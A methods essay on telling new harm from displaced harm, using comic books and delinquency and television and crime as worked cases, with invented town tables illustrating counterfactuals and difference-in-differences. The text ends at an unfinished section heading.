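# Telling new harm from displaced harm when judging a technology's social effects

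## What new harm and displaced harm are

Some of the harm that people do or suffer through a technology is new harm, which would not have happened without the technology. The rest is displaced harm, which would have happened anyway by some other means. A fraudster who switches from letters to email causes displaced harm, because his victims would have lost their money by letter too. A fraudster who took up the trade only because email made it cheap causes new harm.

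The distinction affects how much harm a restriction on a technology can prevent. If most bullying by phone would otherwise happen in the corridor, a school that takes phones away mostly moves the bullying rather than reducing it. The question of whether harm is new or displaced has come up with comic books, television, violent films, video games and social media. It now comes up with artificial intelligence, where analysts use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a system adds beyond a stated baseline.

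### The definitions and the arithmetic

A channel is a means by which people do or suffer a harm. For bullying, phones are one channel and school is another. Total harm is all harm of a given kind in a population, through every channel. The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same period without the technology.

The counterfactual is easy to confuse with conditions before the technology arrived. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), a manual for judging spending proposals, requires officials to compare each proposal with "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue. Those arrangements may include a trend, so business as usual next year can differ a good deal from conditions last year. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, and *Test, learn, adapt*, from the poverty research network J-PAL, describes every evaluation method as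 an attempt to approximate it with a comparison group.

The remaining terms follow from these:

- New harm = total harm with the technology − total harm in the counterfactual.
- Displaced harm = harm now done through the technology that would otherwise have happened through another channel, place, time or method.
- Displacement share = displaced harm ÷ all harm done through the technology.

Suppose a town has 1,000 cases of some harm a year before a technology arrives, all through old channels. A few years later it has 1,100 a year, 400 through the technology and 700 through old channels. If the town would still have had 1,000 cases without the technology, then 100 of the 400 are new and 300 are displaced. But if cases were falling for unrelated reasons and would have reached 900 anyway, 200 are new and 200 are displaced.

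| Cases the town would have had without the technology (invented) | New harm | Displaced harm | Displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 300 | 75% |
| 900 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 700 | 400 | 0 | 0% |

A journalist's report that the technology was involved in 400 cases fits every row. So do the 700 cases in old channels and the 1,000 from earlier years, so even together these figures can't show which row is right. Lowering the counterfactual by one case moves one case from the displaced column to the new one, so the whole dispute is about a figure that nobody can count.

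The table also rests on the assumption that the technology affects old channels only by drawing cases away from them. If the left-hand column held 1,200, the old channels would have lost 500 cases although only 400 turned up in the new one, so the technology must have prevented at least 100. If it held 600, new harm would be 500, more than the 400 cases that happened through the technology. Some of the extra harm must then have occurred in old channels, as when an argument that began online ends in a fight at school.

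The "elimination test" proposed in Wall's *What are Cybercrimes?* gives a rough guess at the displacement share. The test is to imagine the internet gone and consider what would happen to the offence. Offenders who use a computer only to communicate or look up victims would switch to other means, so the displacement share is close to 100%. Old crimes such as fraud, committed on a scale that the internet made possible, would continue at a lower volume and across fewer countries, so their share is somewhere between zero and 100%. The last group of offences would vanish, so their share is zero. Wall put spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) in this group.

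The test's result depends on how broadly one defines the harm. Without email there would be no phishing emails, but people would still steal money by deception, and some phishers would presumably turn to the telephone. An analyst who defines the harm by its channel will always find that none of it was displaced, so the definition has to name the damage to the victim, not the means.

### The kinds of displacement

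Criminologists have studied displacement mostly as a side effect of crime prevention, in which offenders look for another opportunity when the police or a shopkeeper blocks one. Andresen's entry *Displacement* (2010) traces the usual list of five kinds of displacement to the criminologist Thomas Reppetto in the 1970s, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists the same five.

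- **Time:** offenders wait for a temporary police crackdown to end, an example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.
- **Place:** burglars leave a district with a neighbourhood watch for one without.
- **Target:** robbers in Switzerland turned from banks with tighter security to unprotected ones, and the total number of bank robberies did not fall, according to a study that Smith, Wolanin and Worthington (2003), in *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement*, cite.
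- **Method:** pickpockets who used to rob inattentive people unnoticed start staging distractions, as EUCPN (2022), the European Crime Prevention Network, describes.
- **Type of offence:** thieves who find parked cars too hard to steal turn to carjacking.

Some lists include a sixth kind, in which a new offender takes the place of one who has stopped. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls this "replacement" and uses "displacement" only for offenders who change what they do to keep offending.

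A new technology attracts people to a channel, whereas a crackdown shuts them out of one. Smith and colleagues allow for this, noting that credit cards, which were meant to cut the theft of cash, gave thieves account details to steal. The main shift with a technology is therefore usually in method, though other kinds of shift tend to come with it. A fraudster who moves to email can also reach different victims, in other countries, at any hour.

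The people who do harm through a new channel may not be the ones who used the old one. Smith and colleagues describe a Canadian study by Mativat and Tremblay of counterfeit card fraud, which rose sharply between 1992 and 1994. The study examined whether criminals who had been altering stolen cards had moved over to counterfeiting. It found that the two groups were quite different people, and that counterfeiting took particular skills, such as making holograms, and the right connections. This is evidence for new harm but not proof, because a newcomer may take money from a victim whom an established offender would otherwise have found.

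### Changes that a count can hide or invent

Better recording can make more harm visible even when harm hasn't increased. Police in England and Wales recorded 3.6 million crimes, excluding fraud and computer misuse, in the year to March 2015 and about 5.2 million in the year to March 2026. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics attributes the rise largely to improved recording. Its household survey, in which interviewers ask people what crimes they have suffered whether or not they told the police, shows long-term falls in theft, criminal damage and violence since the mid-1990s. Victims reported only about 36% of the incidents in the latest survey to the police, so many crimes go unrecorded, and recording more of them can look like an increase in crime.

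In the invented town, if 100 cases a year went unnoticed before the technology, and parents now notice every case because messages stay on the phone, the true total was 1,100 all along. If nothing else changed, new harm is zero. Harm can also appear to fall when it shifts from well-recorded channels to a badly recorded one. According to *Measuring cybercrime in Europe*, a volume from a conference of the Council of Europe and the European Union, victims seldom report online crimes to the police, and such crimes seldom appear in national statistics, even though the best estimates make them a third to more than half of all crime in Europe.

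The severity of harm and the people it falls on can change while the number of cases stays the same. Criminologists call displacement "benign" when the resulting harm is lighter, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and "malign" when it is heavier, falls on more vulnerable people, or falls repeatedly on a few victims. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 equally damaging cases move to a channel where each does 50% more damage. The count is still 1,000 and the displacement share is 100%, but total damage rises by 20% (600 + 400 × 1.5 = 1,200). David, in the *Conclusions* to *Networked Crime* (2023), thinks most of the interest lies in such changes. He finds that digital networks create a wholly new kind of offence only in pure hacking, where the computer is both tool and target, and he looks to scale and severity for everything else.

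A technology may also prevent harm, sometimes of the same kind it helps to cause. Farrell and Birks (2018), in *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?*, attribute much of the long fall in burglary and car theft to better security devices. As vehicle crime fell in Britain and Australia, the average age of stolen cars rose, which fits with newer cars having better locks. Only burglaries with forced entry declined. In the invented town, the fall of 300 cases in old channels could consist of 250 that moved to the technology and 50 that it prevented. The 400 technology cases would then be 250 displaced and 150 additional. New harm would still be 100, because it is the difference between totals, but the displacement share would be 62.5% instead of the 75% in the table.

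### What the different kinds of evidence can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who gets the technology and who does not. This makes systematic differences between the groups unlikely, so a later difference in harm is probably due to the technology. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* treats this as the strongest design. An experiment may still not measure the effect people are arguing about. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, distinguishes local effects, which occur when one person starts or stops while everyone else carries on, from global effects, which occur when a whole population does so. He adds that the effect of quitting after years of use may not be the reverse of the effect of joining for the first time. Experiments can also miss displaced harm. If a bullied pupil leaves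 an app and the bullies pick on a classmate instead, an experiment that follows only the pupil will record a benefit. Experiments that allocate whole schools or towns by chance detect more of this displacement but cost more.

*Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as an event outside the researcher's control that exposes some people to a change and leaves others unexposed or less exposed. Its example is Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018, which researchers evaluated by comparing trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions with those in England, which had no such policy. The usual calculation is difference-in-differences, the change in the place that got the technology minus the change over the same period in a place that did not. If a similar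 town without the technology went from 1,000 cases to 900, new harm in the first town is 100 − (−100) = 200, the third row of the table. As the UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* points out, this assumes that harm in the two places would have followed parallel trends without the technology, which earlier data can make plausible but cannot prove. The comparison town must also be unaffected by the technology. If fraudsters in the first town begin to email people in the second, harm rises there too and the estimate comes out too low.

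When heavy use of a technology correlates with suffering, the technology may be causing the suffering, people may use it more because they were already suffering, or something else, such as loneliness, may cause both. Opposite trends over time are just as ambiguous. Burglary and car theft fell in many countries while online crime grew, and several criminologists suggested that offenders had moved online. Farrell and Birks reject this, mainly because of the timing. Burglary and theft in the United States had been declining since the early 1980s, and property crime in England and Wales peaked in 1992–93, but in 1993 only about 2% of Americans and 0.5% of Britons used the internet. Phone theft also rose, which would be surprising if offenders were leaving street crime. The timing argument seems decisive about how the fall began, but less so about later years, when some offenders could have switched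 to fraud. *Understanding Crime Trends in a Hybrid Society*, by Aebi, Miró-Llinares and Caneppele, has since reopened the debate. A correlation can sometimes rule out an explanation, when the supposed cause came after the effect, but it can seldom establish one.

Researchers often give the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary between people, so that results from different questionnaires are on a common scale. If distress scores average 50 with an SD of 10, an effect of 0.1 SD is one point. This is negligible for the average person, who on a bell-shaped distribution would move from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The change is proportionally larger at the extremes. The share of people scoring above 70 rises from about 2.3% to 2.9%, which in a population of a million is roughly 6,000 more people in serious distress. This assumes that everyone's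 score rises by the same amount, which an average effect doesn't show. The SD also depends on the group measured, so one point is 0.1 SD here but 0.2 SD in a group whose scores vary half as much.

### The order of work

An assessment starts by naming the harm and its channels and checking whether anyone has compared people who had the technology with people who did not, which is the central question in the case of comic books and delinquency. The analyst then compares places before and after the technology arrived, as researchers could with television. The analyst also counts what the activity replaces, because people watching a violent film or playing a game are not doing something else at the time. Judging social media's effect on teenage mental health requires evidence from trends, rollouts and experiments together. Restrictions allow a further check, since harm may reappear in another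 channel when one is closed. After these steps, the analyst can judge how far earlier media scares apply to the next technology, and set a baseline for AI misuse before looking at the evidence on fraud, sexual imagery and influence campaigns.

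## Checking for a comparison group: comic books and delinquency

The fact that delinquents at a clinic read comic books is evidence against comics only if other children read them less. American critics of comics in the late 1940s and early 1950s rarely checked this, so their case was weak even apart from the question of displacement.

### The charge against comics

In March 1954, American newsstands carried about 422 comic-book titles, roughly a quarter of them crime and horror comics. Staff of a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency (offences by children and teenagers) estimated that this quarter sold some 20 million copies a month. The subcommittee held hearings on comics on 21 and 22 April and 4 June (Library of Congress, 2022). The transcript, *Juvenile Delinquency (Comic Books)* (U.S. Senate, 1954), reprints much of the research that both sides of the debate relied on.

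The best-known witness was Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who directed the Lafargue Clinic in Harlem. His book *Seduction of the Innocent* (Wertham, 1954) has a chapter on the "contribution" of crime comics to delinquency. He told the senators that he and his colleagues had been studying the question since the winter of 1945–46, and that for most of that time more than 500 children a year had come to his attention. The researchers used interviews, intelligence and reading tests, drawings and dreams. In 1948 Wertham had told *Collier's* magazine that comics were a distinct influence on every delinquent or disturbed child in the study.

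His claim was narrower than that sounds. In his testimony, which the U.S. Senate also printed, he said that nobody versed in such research would call comics the only cause of delinquency. He called them "an important contributing factor in many cases" and thought they worked mainly on normal children. But he also said he knew of many crimes that children had committed purely in imitation, and would never have committed without learning the technique from a comic. This is a claim of new harm because it concerns what would have happened without comics.

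### What a clinic cannot see

Most children read comics. Leverett Gleason, a former president of the publishers' association, put regular readers at well over 75% of those aged 4 to 19. He had an industry to defend, but Wertham also spoke of comics reaching many millions of children. Because comics were so widely read, most delinquents would have read them too.

Suppose a town has 1,000 children, 100 of them delinquent, and 90% of each group read comics.

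| Invented town | Read comics | Do not | Total | Share who read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquent | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| Other children | 810 | 90 | 900 | 90% |
| Share delinquent | 10% | 10% | 10% | |

A clinic that treats delinquents sees only the top row. Nine in ten of its patients read comics, and a careful interviewer will hear a lot about the stories, but comic readers in this town are no more likely to be delinquent than non-readers.

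If the top row stays the same but the row below it changes, so does the association. If only 70% of the other children read comics, 12.5% of readers are delinquent (90 of 720) against 3.6% of non-readers (10 of 280), a strong association. If 97% of them read comics, the figures are 9.3% (90 of 963) and 27% (10 of 37), and comics look protective. The clinic's files would be the same in all three towns, and thousands more patients would make the top row more precise without adding any information about the row below.

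Frederic Thrasher, a sociologist at New York University, made this objection in a 1949 article that the subcommittee put on its record. He compared Wertham with Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who believed that born criminals could be identified by physical features such as a low forehead or large ears. Charles Goring discredited the theory when he looked for the same features in people outside prison and found them just as often. Wertham said that he had control groups of non-delinquents. Thrasher replied that Wertham had never described these groups or explained how he matched them to his patients, and had published no statistical summary.

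Thrasher also complained that Wertham had not shown that delinquents who read no comics committed different kinds of offence. If non-readers committed the same kinds of offence, the readers might well have committed theirs without comics.

Thrasher concluded that nobody had produced acceptable evidence that reading comics "has, or has not" a significant relation to delinquency. He had reason to be careful about clearing comics, since his 1927 study of 1,313 Chicago gangs had traced gang names and ideas for vandalism to comic strips.

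Some arguments in defence of comics were no better than Wertham's. Ben Solomon, who edited a digest for youth leaders, pointed out that 99% of children who read comics, watched television and went to the cinema never got into trouble. But that would still be true if comics had doubled the share of children who got into trouble from 0.5% to 1%.

According to *The Fifth Horseman* (2013), a history of the federal inquiries, Senator Estes Kefauver's committee on organised crime sent a questionnaire in 1950 to 64 public officials, eight child guidance experts and ten comic-book publishers. It included the right question, which was whether delinquency would have increased if there had been no crime comics. Most of those who replied saw no connection between comics and delinquency, and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, doubted that taking comics away from children would reduce delinquency.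 But these were opinions, and the respondents were no more able than Wertham to observe what would have happened without crime comics. The committee had also wanted to ask whether delinquency rose after the First World War, before comic books existed, which would have allowed a comparison between periods, but it dropped that question because there were no data.

New York State's committee on comics had the same difficulty. It declared flatly in 1951 that crime comics contributed to delinquency, but in December 1952 its chairman, Joseph Carlino, told a U.S. House committee that New York's attempts to prove the link had failed.

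### Studies that compared groups

A few researchers did collect both rows of the table. Carl Rush of the American Psychological Association summarised their work in a letter to the subcommittee, which the U.S. Senate printed with the hearings. The most relevant study was by Thomas Hoult, who in 1949 reported on 235 children aged 10 to 17. Delinquents and non-delinquents read about the same number of "harmless" comics, but delinquents read many more "questionable" or "harmful" ones. He and Lois Hoult then wrote *Are Comic Books a Menace?* (Hoult and Hoult, 1950), which covers a questionnaire given to more than 1,800 children, 235 of them classed as delinquent. The matching number suggests that both articles draw on the same delinquents.

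This is better evidence than anything Wertham published, and it supports his view. It also shows that the invented 90% figure fits comics in general better than the kind he worried about, which fewer children read. But it doesn't rule out selection, the possibility that the children who chose violent comics already differed from the others. A second invented town shows how selection can produce a difference like Hoult's even when comics have no effect.

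| Invented district | Children | Read crime comics | Delinquent readers | Delinquent non-readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 200 | 150 | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Richer | 800 | 200 | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Both together | 1,000 | 350 | 40 of 350 (11.4%) | 40 of 650 (6.2%) |

Within each district, readers and non-readers are equally likely to be delinquent. In the town as a whole, readers are nearly twice as likely, because the poorer district has more delinquency and more readers. Half of the 80 delinquents read crime comics, compared with about a third of the other children. In 1944, Howard Rowland suggested something similar about radio crime dramas. Children from high-delinquency areas listened to them proportionately more, and he thought the same economic and cultural conditions probably produced both the delinquency and the taste for the programmes.

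A researcher could deal with this by comparing children only with others from the same district. That would not remove differences in temperament, since a boy who enjoys fighting may also enjoy stories about it. It also would not correct for who gets labeled "delinquent". Thrasher noted that official figures missed much of the delinquency in prosperous areas, so a group of known delinquents partly reflects which children the police watch.

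Rush proposed examining the same children periodically over several years. This would at least show whether the reading or the trouble came first, though he warned that it would cost more than an individual researcher could afford. Without such a study, people who thought comics were harmless were also guessing. Herbert Lewin, a child psychologist who had looked into the reading habits of nearly 260 boys aged 12 and 13, concluded that heavy comic reading could be a symptom of maladjustment but was rarely its cause. His example was a habitual young thief who loved comics, and he felt "safe to say" that the reading had not made the boy steal. One case history cannot establish that, just as Wertham's case histories could not establish that comics made children delinquent.

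### What Wertham changed

Wertham told the senators that he had written his book "with the greatest scientific care" and would repeat every word of it under oath. The Library of Congress opened his papers to researchers in 2010. Carol Tilley, a professor of library and information science at the University of Illinois, went to them looking for letters he said he had received from librarians. Tilley (2013) recalls that by the end of her first day she had noticed inconsistencies between his sources and his book, although some of the evidence was unaltered.

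Carol Tilley's 2012 article in *Information & Culture* concluded that Fredric Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence", as quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*. Many quotations in his book *Seduction of the Innocent* did not match his notes, according to *Censorship 2013* (2014), from the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which campaigns against censorship of comics. He also revised children's ages and left out other possible causes of their behaviour, according to a University of Illinois press release, *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*

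Wertham's omissions do the most damage to his argument. A case history is persuasive when it includes everything that might have led a child into trouble, so that readers can judge how much comics explain. *“A special devotee of Batman”? Not Really* (2013), a post on the children's-book blog Oz and Ends, relays one of Tilley's examples, in which a patient described learning criminal techniques from "the movies" as well as from comics, but Wertham mentioned only the comics. The patient might have learned the same techniques from movies alone, so the omitted detail was evidence that the harm was displaced.

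Still, the fabrication and the missing comparison are separate faults. Even if Wertham had copied every note faithfully, his files would have filled only the top row of the table. His dishonesty also doesn't show that comics are harmless, since Hoult's finding, for example, doesn't depend on Wertham's notes.

### What case files are good for

Thrasher suspected that the clinic's interviewers had asked leading questions, but Wertham described a more sensible method. He told the senators that he did not ask children whether a comic had made them do something, any more than he would ask a child why he had measles. He once talked to a delinquent for an hour without mentioning the offence. This avoided putting words in children's mouths, but it left the judgement about causes entirely to Wertham.

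Cases like his can reveal a mechanism. Some children told him that they had followed a comic when they planned a robbery but improved on it by going in through the side door instead of the small window above a door. If the account is accurate, children did sometimes copy techniques from comics, which researchers can test. The sociologist Paul Cressey had found that boys in a high-crime district of New York who were already inclined to crime sometimes used methods they had seen in films, but he found no significant effect of films on delinquency there.

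When children copy a crime technique from comics, the harm may be either displaced or new. Robert Felix, the director of the National Institute of Mental Health, doubted that comics started children on delinquency but thought they might teach them how to commit it. On that view, comics mainly changed the methods of children who would have offended anyway. Wertham answered that a child who does not know the method cannot carry out the crime. This would make some of the harm new, and it is plausible for crimes that take skill. But the subcommittee's staff analysed crime comics and found that most of the crimes took little finesse. Murderers usually used guns, and robbers relied on holdups and safe-blowing. A few stories did give practical tips, such as picking pockets in a cafeteria, where a man will hesitate to drop his tray.

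A handful of cases can come close to proof when a harm is very rare and has almost no other cause. Doctors recognised around 1961 that the sedative thalidomide was damaging unborn children partly because the limb defects it caused were so unusual. In such cases, everyone already knows that the harm almost never occurs without the exposure. Wertham's closest equivalent was eye injuries. He said that comics showed them constantly and that delinquents had begun to inflict them in ways he had never heard of years before. Hospital records showing that such attacks were once almost unknown would have made this a serious argument, but he offered only his memory. Delinquency as a whole was common long before comics and had many known causes.

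Wertham also answered the displacement argument. In a 1953 article in *Ladies' Home Journal* he wrote that public health officials have little sympathy for the claim that people spared one disease would only fall sick with another, and he accused the comics industry of reasoning the same way. He was right about diseases, since removing a known poison usually does reduce total illness, and a critic who assumes 100% displacement needs evidence as much as one who assumes none. But doctors know what a poison does before they ban it, and people still disagreed about whether comics did anything comparable.

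### The Comics Code

While the dispute continued, publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America and, on 26 October 1954, adopted a code that banned horror and terror comics but not crime comics. Reviewers were to inspect each comic before printing, and approved comics carried a seal. The system lasted until 2011, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The subcommittee had collected expert opinion and had not measured any correlation itself, though the Center describes it as having found "some correlation" between comics and delinquency.

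The U.S. Senate's interim report, *Comic Books and Juvenile Delinquency* (1955), acknowledged that most experts thought comics unlikely to make a delinquent of a well-adjusted child. It also noted that many non-delinquents were avid readers and that Wertham had still not described his control groups. The senators nevertheless supported the new code, arguing that the country should not take the risk and that precautions should not wait for research. That position is reasonable when a precaution has few drawbacks, but this one restricted what every reader could buy. The report also called for large, long-term studies.

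No known study, then or since, has measured whether comics raised total delinquency or whether the Code lowered it. A comparison was possible in the United States, where from about 1948 some communities restricted the sale of crime comics to juveniles while others did not. Canada had banned certain crime comics, and Kefauver asked Wertham what had happened to delinquency there. Wertham replied that the law had failed to keep the comics off the stands and that the experiment was "not yet completely evaluated". If children kept reading the comics, delinquency rates after the ban could not show the comics' effect.

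The Code was a poorer test because publishers adopted it nationwide at once, leaving no unaffected region for comparison. Television was also spreading through the same homes at the time, so either the Code or television could have caused a change in delinquency after 1954.

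## Comparing places before and after arrival: television and crime

Television reached the last American cities more than ten years after it reached the first. Researchers can therefore compare how harm changed in places with and without television during that period, and estimate how much television added. The Comics Code did not allow such a comparison. Economists have since used the same method for broadband and for Facebook, which opened to American colleges a few at a time.

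### Difference-in-differences

Suppose one town gets television in 1950 and another in 1954, and the police in both count thefts.

| Thefts a year (invented) | 1949 | 1952 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town (television from 1950) | 1,000 | 1,150 | +150 |
| Late town (television from 1954) | 800 | 880 | +80 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +70 |

Difference-in-differences uses the late town's rise of 80 thefts to estimate how much theft would have risen in the early town without television. This gives a counterfactual of 1,080 thefts in the early town and 70 thefts of new harm. Looking only at the early town would attribute 150 thefts to television, including any caused by population growth. Comparing the two towns only in 1952 would attribute 270 to it, even though the early town had more theft to begin with.

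The calculation depends on the assumption of parallel trends. In the notation of *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025), Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes before and after, a superscript 0 marks the value without the technology, and A shows whether a place got it. E stands for an average. The assumption is

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰),

or in words, the average change without the technology is the same in both groups. The early town's actual change is new harm plus the change it would have had anyway. The late town's is only the change it would have had anyway. If those two background changes are equal, subtraction removes them and leaves new harm. Harm must also not shift before the technology arrives, in anticipation of it.

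Trends can be parallel in numbers but not in percentages, or the reverse. Theft in the late town rose by 10%. If theft in the early town would also have risen by 10%, its counterfactual is 1,100 and new harm is only 50. Earlier years may show whether theft in the two towns used to move together in numbers or in percentages. Without that check, the estimate of new harm can depend on which one the analyst chooses.

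Harm that crosses from one place to the other also distorts the comparison. *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) reports that Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks cut purchases in the city, but purchases rose in neighbouring areas, probably because people shopped across the boundary. Comparing the city with its suburbs would count each relocated purchase twice, as a fall in one place and a rise in the other. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, separates two errors in such cases. The comparison places no longer show what would have happened without the policy, and the places that got the policy are also affected by neighbours that got it.

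In the invented towns, suppose television drew some early-town residents into crime and they committed 20 of the late town's thefts in 1952. The late town's background rise was then 60, so new harm in the early town was 90 thefts. Adding the 20 in the late town brings the total to 110, but the calculation still gives 70. A distant comparison town avoids this problem but is less likely to share the early town's trend.

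### American cities and the licence freeze

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped granting new television licences from September 1948 to April 1952 because stations in neighbouring markets were interfering with one another. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, by the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), uses the uneven arrival of television to study children's learning and reports that signals already reached half the population by 1950. Most of the other half had to wait for this freeze to end, for a technical reason unrelated to crime.

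Hennigan, Calder and colleagues (1982), in *Impact of the introduction of television on crime in the United States*, compared FBI crime figures for places that got television before and after the freeze. They looked for a jump in crime around 1951 in places that had television by then, compared with places still waiting for it. They then looked for the same jump in the waiting places around 1955, when television reached them. Researchers call this design a switching replication. A coincidence might explain one jump, but to explain both it would have to recur four years later in different places.

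Violent crime, burglary and car theft showed no consistent effect. Larceny, which is theft without force or a break-in, rose on both occasions, in city and state figures alike. Imitation probably doesn't explain the rise, since crime shows portrayed larceny much less often than violence. Hennigan and colleagues tentatively attributed it to advertising and the comfortable lives on screen, which may have made viewers feel deprived.

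This is good evidence about quick effects, though only for crimes in the FBI's figures. The design would miss an effect on small children that appeared when they grew up.

### Playgrounds in remote places

In 1973 a Canadian town that researchers called "Notel" was about to get television, which poor reception had kept out. Tannis Williams and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared it with "Unitel", which already received one Canadian channel, and "Multitel", which received that channel and three American networks. Observers recorded physical and verbal aggression among children in school playgrounds in 1973 and 1975. *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour* (Joy, 1978), a thesis from the project, covers 120 children observed in each of those years. Aggression rose significantly in Notel and did not change significantly in the other towns. The rise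 included children who were not aggressive to begin with.

The psychiatrist Brandon Centerwall gives a more striking figure in The Public Interest (1993). He reports that the team observed 45 children in both years, and that aggression rose by 160% among those in Notel. If each town supplied a third of the children, this figure describes about 15 of them. Notel was also the only town in the study where television was introduced, so a change in playground supervision there between 1973 and 1975 would have looked just like an effect of television, however many children the team watched.

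A study in northern Manitoba partly answers this objection. Gary Granzberg and his colleagues followed 49 boys in two Indigenous communities, one of which got television in 1973 and the other in 1977. Aggressiveness rose in the first community while staying the same in the second, then rose in the second when television arrived there.

Joy thought the most probable cause of the increase in aggression in Notel was excitement at an unfamiliar medium, which should fade as television becomes ordinary. She still expected the increase to last, because children also learn from television that aggression is acceptable and works. Two years of data can't show whether she was right.

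In March 1995, broadcast television reached St Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic that had 5,644 inhabitants in 1994. For *Children's Playground Behaviour Across Five Years of Broadcast Television* (2000), Charlton, Panting and colleagues filmed children aged three to eight in two school playgrounds in 1994 and again in 2000. They compared the rates of eight kinds of behaviour in eight groupings, such as one boy or a pair of girls. Nine of the 64 comparisons showed a statistically significant change, and about three would be expected by chance alone. Antisocial behaviour fell in two of the nine and rose in none. Friendly behaviour fell in five and rose in two. *Monitoring Children's Behaviour in a Remote Community* also found little difference between teachers' ratings of nursery classes in 1993 and 2000.

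St Helena had no comparison island, so this is a before-and-after study. If something else was making the children gentler over those years, it could have hidden a harmful effect of television. Videos had also been available on the island since 1979, although three- and four-year-olds watched only about 11 minutes of them a day in 1994. Charlton and colleagues note that some households in Notel had picked up weak signals before 1973 and that other residents watched at friends' houses, which would make television's measured effect there too small.

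The results from Notel and St Helena may differ because the places do. Secondary pupils on St Helena told researchers that it was hard to misbehave there because "everyone watches you". If so, television might teach children aggression that close supervision stops them from showing. The results from both places are weak evidence about crime in a large city.

### Three national homicide rates

The most dramatic claim about television and crime comes from comparing whole countries. South Africa's government banned television until 1975 because Afrikaner leaders feared that British and American programmes would favour English speakers. Centerwall's 1989 study, which he summarised in The Public Interest, compared homicide rates among white South Africans, among white Americans and in Canada, where 97% of people were white in 1951. Between 1945 and 1974, the rate rose by 93% among white Americans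 and by 92% in Canada, but fell by 7% among white South Africans.

The North American homicide rates doubled ten to fifteen years after television arrived. Centerwall explained the delay by arguing that television shapes young children, while most killers are adults. He estimated that without television the United States would have half as much violent crime, with 10,000 fewer homicides, 70,000 fewer rapes and 700,000 fewer injurious assaults a year.

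He considered other causes. Income per head grew by 75% in the United States, 124% in Canada and 86% in South Africa, so economic growth could not explain why only South Africa avoided the rise. He argued that civil unrest could not explain the American rise because Canada had the same rise without the unrest. He also rejected changes in age structure, urbanisation, alcohol, capital punishment and guns as explanations.

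This procedure can rule out only the causes on the list, and only as the sole explanation for all the figures. Homicide might have risen in the United States partly because of unrest and in Canada for some other reason. With only three countries, any other difference between North America and white South Africa fits the figures as well as television does. White South Africans were a ruling minority under apartheid, so it is hard to believe that their homicide rate would have followed the same trend as Canada's if both had had television.

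The delay makes a false match easier to find. Someone who can choose the lag after seeing the curves can link a rise in the 1960s to almost anything that spread through North America in the decade after the war. Centerwall had a reason for his lag, which was that he thought only viewing before adolescence mattered. But his dates don't fit it very well. He reported that homicide among white Americans began to rise in 1958. An 18-year-old in 1958 had been nine in 1949, when 8% of Americans who had finished high school had a television, and 4% of those who had not, according to the polling data that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite. Few adults in 1958 can have had a television for more than the last years of their childhood.

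Centerwall had better evidence from within the United States, where homicide rose first in the regions, cities and racial groups that got television first. This comparison is closer to difference-in-differences. But the markets that got television by 1951 had, on average, five times the population and 24% higher income per head than those that got it later. Television may therefore have arrived first in the big cities where homicide was about to rise for other reasons.

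A small effect on aggression doesn't rule out a large effect on homicide. Critics of Centerwall doubted that television could double the homicide rate, because studies of schoolchildren usually find that it has only a small effect on aggression. He replied that murderers, about one American in 20,000 each year in the mid-1950s, are so extreme in their aggression that homicide would double if 8% of people moved from below-average to above-average aggression. His arithmetic is right if aggression follows a bell curve: moving 8% of people past the old average means a shift of about 0.2 SD, which raises the share beyond the old one-in-20,000 point to about one in 9,000. But we can't tell from playground studies whether aggression follows a bell curve all the way out to murderers, or whether it rises equally in everyone.

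Jensen (2001), in *Invention of Television as a Cause of Homicide*, reanalysed the national figures together with other trends. Once he included family breakdown and alcohol use, the link between television and American homicide disappeared, and the results for Canada and South Africa were similar. This contradicts Centerwall's dismissal of alcohol. It doesn't fully rule out an effect of television, because if television contributed to family breakdown, holding family breakdown constant would remove part of television's own effect. The answer depends heavily on which causes the analyst includes, because the figures cover only a few decades and several causes rose together.

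Crime trends after Centerwall's study further weakened his case. American violent crime peaked in the early 1990s and then fell sharply, as the book chapter *Television Violence* recounts. A critic in the magazine Reason had argued that a drop in crime would cast doubt on any link with television violence, since the amount on air kept growing. But Centerwall's theory concerned television in general, and by the 1990s most American adults under 40 had grown up with it, so the theory predicts that violent crime would level off at a high rate. The drop is still a problem for his theory because it means that other influences can change violent crime a lot within a few years, and they could also have raised it in the 1960s.

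Ferguson, in *Does Movie or Video Game Violence Predict Societal Violence?*, found that the correlation between film violence and the American homicide rate also depended on the period studied. Between 1920 and 2005, the two rose and fell together in the middle of the century, but the relationship reversed in the early and late decades, so a study of only the middle decades would have found a link.

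### People born in the same city

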